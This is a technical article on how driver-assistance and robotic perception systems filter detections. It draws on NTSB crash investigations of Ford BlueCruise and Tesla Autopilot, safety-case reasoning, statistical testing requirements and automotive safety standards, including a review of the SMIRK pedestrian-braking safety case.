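The NTSB addressed two of its six new recommendations to Ford. In the first, it asked for better driver monitoring, including warnings about repeated short glances away from the road. In the second, it asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to limit how far the car can exceed the speed limit, taking account of what the system can do. Ford's speed-limit function let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. In the Philadelphia work zone, that would have allowed 65 mph,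 roughly the speed at which the rule for ignoring stationary objects takes effect.

The recommendation most relevant to the rule is that the US Department of Transportation create guidelines that set maximum speeds for partial automation based on the system's overall capabilities. Applied strictly, this could mean that a car whose cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles at 62 mph should not offer hands-free driving at 80 mph. The rule could then stay as it is, but drivers would no longer use hands-free mode at speeds where the rule applies.

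The NTSB also wants NHTSA to require carmakers to record data about partial automation, including alerts, faults and refusals to activate. To settle a case like San Antonio, investigators would also need the log to show whether cruise control had a stationary object on its list but did not respond to it because of the rule.

### A Tesla and a fire truck

A crash in Culver City, California, shows that a car can fail to respond to a stationary vehicle at a much lower speed. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a 2014 Tesla Model S was using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, in heavy traffic on 22 January 2018. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved right to avoid a fire truck parked across the lane. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla sped up from 21 mph towards the 80 mph its driver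 had set. It detected the truck 0.49 seconds before impact, gave a warning, and hit it at about 31 mph. The truck was empty, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

Tesla's emergency braking did not activate. Tesla told the NTSB that the radar and the camera had to agree before the system would brake, and that a complex or unusual shape could delay or prevent a vehicle's classification as a threat. Under this AND rule, a miss by either sensor was enough to prevent braking. The NTSB had no camera data from the car, so it could not determine which sensor was late.

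The NTSB quotes a warning in the Tesla owner's manual that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph and when the vehicle in front moves out of the way. This warning is about performance and is not evidence of a programmed cut-off, and the Tesla was traveling well below 50 mph. The NTSB does not describe any rule in the car that discarded stationary objects.

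The Tesla detected the truck about half a second before impact, much as the Ford detected the Elantra, but at a speed where Ford's rule would not have applied. This helps interpret the Philadelphia log, because it shows that late detection and a demanding standard for emergency braking can cause this kind of crash without such a rule. As in the Ford cases, the NTSB listed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation first among the causes, followed by a design that let him disengage from driving.

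### The risk of braking for nothing

Ford defends the rule by arguing that needless braking at high speed is also dangerous. It told the NTSB that it balances the risk of false detections against the need to respond, and that it believes its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry. Ford would not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to trigger emergency braking in conditions like those of the two crashes.

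The best evidence on needless braking comes from an investigation NHTSA opened in February 2022 into sudden slowing in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints among an estimated 416,000 cars, and no crashes. The investigation covered 695,000 cars by the time the agency closed it on 29 June 2026. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports about 25,900 incidents in total, and no crashes or injuries.

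NHTSA closed its probe into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Reported incidents had also become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), which reports that NHTSA credited software updates from early 2022. The fall in complaints can't show whether those updates also made the cars slower to respond to real obstacles.

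Even with no crashes in 25,900 incidents, the true crash rate could be as high as about one in 8,600, if each incident were an independent chance of a crash. On the same kind of roads, a group of cars less than a fifth the size had four BlueCruise crashes into stationary vehicles, which killed three people. On these numbers, failing to brake looks like the much more dangerous error.

However, the comparison favours the critics of Ford's rule more than it should. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) describes the typical event as a drop of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed, with no complete stop and no emergency braking. These events are good evidence that mild, needless slowing seldom leads to a crash, but weak evidence about a full emergency stop in front of a lorry. The Ford figures include crashes that the rule may not have caused, and nobody has published how often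 Ford's cars would brake needlessly without it. Complaints about Tesla rose after it stopped using radar in 2021, according to the same article, so radar is evidently not the only source of needless braking.

The Tesla record weakens the case for giving no response at all. A car could respond to a doubtful stationary object by slowing gently and alerting the driver. Slowing from 72 to 62 mph would bring it to the speed where Ford's rule stops applying, and cruise control could then brake properly if the object turned out to be real. At 2 metres per second squared, this takes a little over two seconds and about 70 metres. It would not have helped in Philadelphia unless the sensors had detected the Elantra much sooner, but it might help on a long, straight road like the one in San Antonio.

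A more basic defence of the rule is Cheng's point that in driver assistance the driver is still in charge and can make up for a miss. Most of the drivers who complained to NHTSA about cruise control avoided a crash because they or the emergency system intervened. But this defence holds only if drivers are watching the road and know when the car will not respond. Research reviewed by the NTSB found that people do more things unrelated to driving when partial automation is on. The manual also does not mention the rule, so a driver who has often seen the car slow for stopped traffic at 50 mph has no reason to expect anything different at 70.

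New standards will press carmakers to change designs like Ford's. From September 2029, a US regulation issued in 2024 will require emergency braking in most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, by day and by night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the braking only has to activate, but even that could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking 45 metres away. In one study the NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash was about 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph.

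The regulation covers emergency braking and collision warnings, so a carmaker could comply with it and still leave cruise control unresponsive to stationary vehicles at high speed. Europe's safety-rating programme, Euro NCAP, now tests how cruise control responds when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Cruise control with Ford's rule would not respond to the stationary vehicle in the fastest of those tests.

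### Maps and colours in the crash evidence

None of these investigations concerned a colour rule or a map region that selects what a detector may report, so we can't tell from them how often such filters fail on public roads. They do include two fixed rules that depend on maps. One is Ford's rule limiting hands-free driving to approved motorways. The NTSB praised this rule because it doesn't rely on drivers to respect the system's limits, but the approved area included the Philadelphia work zone, where the lanes were narrower and the speed limit lower than usual.

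The car's map also still listed the limit there as 55 mph, although the posted limit was 45. When the two conflict, Ford's speed-limit function is meant to use the camera's reading of a sign instead of the map. The function made no difference here because, judging by the car's speed, the driver had not switched it on.

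## How safety arguments for filtered detectors are made

Ford defended its rule on stationary objects by weighing needless braking against missed obstacles. A safety case puts that kind of reasoning in writing so that outsiders can check it. It starts with a claim about what the machine will or won't do. An argument then shows how the claim follows from narrower statements, such as "the code is correct" or "the camera is aligned", each supported by evidence such as a test report. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), a safety case covers a particular application in a specified environment, so a case for one machine does not carry over to another. Even within a single machine's safety case, a filter can be enough to establish one claim without supporting another.

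### Two claims about a weeding robot

Imagine a robot that straddles a vegetable bed and kills weeds with a laser. A camera looks down at the soil, and a hand-written rule accepts only plant-coloured spots inside a fixed area of the image where the bed appears. A network decides which of those spots are weeds, and a mirror steers the laser onto the weeds.

For example, an engineer might claim that the laser never fires outside the bed. The software fires only at spots the network reports, and containment keeps every report inside the accepted area, even if the network mistakes every lettuce for a weed. The engineer still has to show that the accepted area matches the real bed and that the laser hits the point the software chose.

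Both can be measured. If the laser sits 0.8 metres above the soil and its mount slips by one degree, a beam aimed straight down lands 14 millimetres off target. If the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second and fires 0.1 seconds after taking the picture, it has travelled another 30 millimetres, which matters at the end of the bed. Shrinking the accepted area by 50 millimetres on every side would cover both errors. The evidence could be a daily alignment check on a target board, a log of firing delays, and a test of the code on every pixel position. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million positions, so a program can try them all. A mechanical stop on the mirror would support the same claim without any software.

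The claim "the laser never fires at a person" needs a different argument. The colour rule cannot be relied on to exclude people, because a farm worker who reaches into the bed may be wearing green gloves. The glove passes the colour rule and is inside the bed, so only the network can prevent the laser from firing at the worker. Even a perfect colour rule would not be enough, because a bare hand can be just behind a leaf that the robot has correctly identified as a weed.

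A barrier is a better basis for this claim. The builder could hang an opaque skirt around the bed, reaching down to the soil, with a switch that cuts power to the laser when anyone lifts it. The evidence would be tests of the switch and measurements of the gaps. The skirt would also block light that a wet stone reflects sideways, which the claim about aiming does not cover. The builder could instead use a person detector that stops the laser, but then a miss becomes the dangerous error, and the builder has to measure how often the detector misses a gloved hand among leaves.

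### Reversing the hazard

When the robot's filter misses a plant, a weed survives. For a car that uses a filter to select candidates for its pedestrian detector, the hazard is instead a missed pedestrian. The car's maker wants to claim that it detects every pedestrian in its path in time to stop, and containment cannot support that claim.

| The argument must show | Robot never fires outside the bed | Car never misses a pedestrian |
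|---|---|---|
| Correct implementation | The code rejects every position outside the area | The code accepts everything the written rule should accept |
| Valid inputs | Camera and laser are aligned | Sensor data, map and position are accurate and recent |
| Filter recall across the operating conditions | Not needed for this claim | Needed for every kind of light, weather and clothing |
| Independence from the detector's failures | Holds if the detector cannot change or bypass the filter | Needed wherever another component is supposed to catch a miss |
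| Safe response when nothing passes | The laser stays off | The car must not take an empty result as proof of a clear road |

The last row is harder for pedestrians than for traffic lights because no map shows where pedestrians will be. An empty result is normal on most stretches of road, so a car that braked for each one would hardly move. The car therefore needs another safeguard, such as a second sensor that does not depend on the filter, or a speed low enough that it can still react in time to a late detection.

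The maker also has to state a tolerable miss rate for the filter and collect enough evidence to support it, because no test can show that the filter will never reject a pedestrian.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a filter misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n pedestrians in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

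n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a detector misses nothing in n independent trials, this supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below about 3/n. With a true miss rate of p, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this chance falls to one in 20 when p is about 3/n, and is lower still for higher miss rates. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000, the detector must be tested on about 30,000 pedestrians and miss none.

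A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one miss in 30,000 trials supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 6,300. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 again, the engineers would need about 47,000 trials with no more than one miss.

The allowed miss rate also has to be split between the filter and the detector. If the whole system may miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and each stage gets half of that, testing the filter alone takes 60,000 trials without a miss. If the maker wants the same assurance separately for day, night, rain and low sun, it needs 60,000 such trials in each condition.

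Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to support a low miss rate, but engineers also need evidence that the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose the filtered camera path misses one pedestrian in 100 and a separate lidar monitor also misses one in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000, and a few hundred trials can support each rate of about 1 in 100. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of the pedestrians the filter has missed, engineers need about 300 filter misses. At one miss per 100 pedestrians, collecting them takes 30,000 pedestrians, as many as testing the combined rate directly. Engineers can collect misses faster by staging conditions in which the filter is known to fail, such as low sun, but this leaves out failures nobody has thought of.

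In all of these sums, a trial is a new pedestrian in a new situation, not another frame of the same one.

### Setting a margin from measured errors

Engineers often choose the margin around a region by judgement. With conformal calibration, they instead set it from errors on examples kept out of training. Suppose a rule uses a map to draw a rectangle where a traffic light should appear. For each of 999 held-out lights, the engineers record how far the rectangle would have to grow to contain the light. They use the 990th smallest of these distances as the margin.

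If the next light comes from the same mixture of situations, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 990th is at least 99 per cent. This holds regardless of how the map, the camera or any network works.

Stricter claims need more data. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 lights and uses the largest distance as the margin. That guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. To be 95 per cent confident that the guarantee holds for the set they did collect, they need about 30,000 lights, as in the calculation for clean trials.

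Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, applied the method to a four-legged robot that crosses rooms full of chairs. A ready-made network draws a box around each chair, and a planner steers between the boxes. Widening the boxes changes the robot's route, and on the new route the robot may see the chairs from angles that the calibration didn't cover. Dixit and colleagues therefore calculated a single number for each calibration room, the smallest widening that made the boxes cover every chair from every position in a fixed sample.

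They wanted at least 85 per cent of new rooms to be free of such errors, and 99 per cent confidence that their own calibration set was good enough to achieve this. The confidence requirement makes the cut-off stricter. In their example of 400 rooms, it would rise from the 85th percentile to roughly the 89th.

The resulting margin was 0.73 metres on each side, which makes a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle nearly two metres wide. To keep the robot from getting stuck, the software treats a spot as occupied only if the widened boxes from every view so far cover it. A single box that fails to cover a chair can therefore erase part of it from the robot's map, so the guarantee has to hold from every position at once.

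The robot stayed safe in 27 of 30 physical layouts. A comparison version, calibrated on average errors instead of worst cases, widened the boxes by only 0.02 metres. It mistook occupied space for free space in every layout and hit a chair in half of them, so the worst-case calibration clearly mattered. The 27 safe runs are consistent with the 85 per cent guarantee but don't confirm it, because they are also consistent with a true safety rate of about 76 per cent. A car would need a rate far above 85 per cent.

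The guarantee depends on new rooms resembling the calibration rooms and on the obstacles staying still. If conditions change, the next error is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank. If dim light meant that every room needed a one-metre margin, a margin of 0.73 metres would fail in all of them, and the calculation would not show it. A margin for traffic lights that engineers set using summer drives carries no guarantee in winter if snow makes the car's position estimate worse. Dixit and colleagues took their margin from simulated rooms, so its use on real chairs also depended on the simulation being representative.

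In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose measuring whether such assumptions still hold. They model the system with a range for each probability of a perception error, instead of a single value, and calculate the worst-case chance of an accident within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the true error rates there lie inside the ranges. The result has two parts, for example "with 90 per cent probability the model applies here, and if it does, at least 99 per cent of journeys are safe".

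For example, suppose the safety calculation allows a filter to miss up to 1 per cent of lights, and engineers test it on 500 lights in a new town. If they start with no view about the miss rate and find two misses, there is about an 88 per cent chance that the true rate is within the limit. If they find nine, the chance is about 3 per cent, and they should not rely on the old safety case in that town. Peper and colleagues tested their method only on a synthetic task and a simple simulated car, where it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

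### What standards require

Standards for road vehicles separate faults in a system from weaknesses in its design. ISO 26262, the established standard on functional safety, covers faults, and would cover an error in the code that draws Apollo's map region. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault. The causes it lists include poor robustness to diverse environmental conditions, the rules of thumb used to combine sensors, and variations in sensor input. The evaluation also covers map information if it can affect safety.

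A colour threshold that works as specified but rejects a washed-out sign is a hazard of this kind. Developers therefore cannot satisfy ISO just by showing that the code matches the specification. ISO also expects them to evaluate known hazardous scenarios and estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. It lists restricting the function as one remedy, for instance by switching it off in conditions where the filter is unreliable. The current edition of the standard dates from 2022, and ISO had a new one at the working-draft stage in July 2026. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks, so a carmaker also needs a security argument if an attacker can move the detector's search region.

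ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to trained components. It explains that uses of AI differ too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed universal requirements, so it concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project. That argument includes a definition of the inputs the component has to handle and periodic re-evaluation once the cars are on the road. A filter determines what the network receives, so a maker that changes the filter's threshold should expect to revisit the argument for the network too. ISO has already marked this first edition for revision.

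UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive themselves. Its third and most recent edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human supervises the driving or stands ready to intervene. A maker that follows it therefore can't rely on an attentive driver to catch what a filter misses, the way Ford does for cruise control.

European aviation's rules for machine learning are still unfinished. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Developers have to define the operating conditions of the component that contains the trained model. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and EASA (2026) refers to a proposed third issue of the guidance. EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for aviation, has listed its machine-learning standard,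 ED-324, as a draft due at the end of 2026.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is more procedural. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe its six stages in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The stages produce 34 documents, data sets and other items. The developers decide which safety requirements the trained component must meet, turn them into measurable targets, and justify the data. They then train the model, test it on data not used in training, and test it again inside the complete system. In a filtered design, if the developers assign requirements only to the network in the first stage, nobody may be responsible for objects that never reach it.

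### A published safety case

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to write a complete public safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. It combines hand-written rules and trained models in a chain:

1. A radar detects an object, and a hand-written rule calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction.
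2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the picture, and a large difference between the original and the copy counts as unfamiliar.
4. Hand-written checks reject physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
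5. If everything agrees, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The system brakes only if every step in the chain passes, so any step can prevent braking. The team judged that missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly could both be fatal. It rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but needless braking as much harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot counteract a sudden emergency stop. The requirements allow the system to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

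The operating conditions are limited to a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line or stands still. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on about 209,000 simulated images that the developers had not used.

| | Limit | Network alone | With the input check |
|---|---|---|---|
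| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the input check, the system produced too many false detections. The check solved that problem but increased the misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement. However, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-frame sequences, while they apply a limit of 3 per cent in their results. The complete system, at 2.3 per cent, fails the written requirement, although the network alone meets it.

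The test images contained only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 additional misses the check caused, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. The team had trained the check on two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, so it probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. One of SMIRK's requirements is to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where the car has least time to react.

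Once the check rejects an object, the software rejects it in every later frame. The team chose this rule because each scenario contains only one object, but it means a single wrong rejection before braking starts can make the software ignore a pedestrian for the rest of the approach.

In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the complete system always began to brake at the earliest possible moment, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. In 13 further scenarios, the system never braked for the cones, cubes and other simple shapes. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes and again found no failures. The system therefore braked in all 50 drives with a pedestrian, which by the 3/n rule supports a miss rate below about 6 per cent. The hundreds of thousands of images can't make up for the small number of drives,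 because they show so few people.

The radar rule has the least evidence behind it. Borg and colleagues checked the four-second threshold against braking distances. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds and can brake to a stop in about 25, so the threshold leaves plenty of room. But the network's targets apply only to objects the radar has already detected, so a pedestrian the radar misses doesn't count as a failure to meet them. The drives tested the radar and the rule as part of the whole system, but every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, a limitation that Borg and colleagues acknowledge. The safety case therefore doesn't establish the filter's recall for a variety of real people.

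When the input check rejects an image, the car does not brake and the driver remains in control. That is defensible for a driver aid, within limits that the Ford crashes illustrate. If a driverless car responded the same way, nobody would brake for the construction worker.

### Whether simple rules are easier to assure

Engineers have good reasons to prefer simple rules. A colour rule that judges one pixel at a time has only 256 × 256 × 256 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and a computer can test them all in seconds. A network that takes in a whole image has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Evidence about the rule's code also stays valid when the developers retrain the network. For the weeding robot's bed area, this kind of evidence and a calibration record cover nearly the whole claim.

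The objection is that such tests check only the code. The 3/n rule doesn't account for complexity, so a one-line threshold and a network with millions of parameters both need about 30,000 trials without a miss to support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. Putting the threshold in front of the network means the maker has a second source of misses to measure. SMIRK shows how easily this measurement is left out, since its four-second rule takes one line to state and its safety case contains far more evidence about the network than about the rule.

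For a car that must not miss a pedestrian, the objection is the stronger argument, but simplicity has some value. An engineer can calculate from a colour rule how much glare will make it reject a given sign, then test at that level or exclude that much glare from the operating conditions. It is much harder to predict the conditions under which a network will fail. SMIRK's developers could hardly have predicted from the weights of their input check that it would reject a construction worker.

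Excluding a condition works only if the car can recognise it. Low sun is relatively easy to recognise, because software can calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's location, and switch the function off when the car is heading towards the sun. The software can't calculate when a glass building will reflect the sun into the camera from another direction, so the maker would still have to measure how often that happens and what the filter misses when it does.
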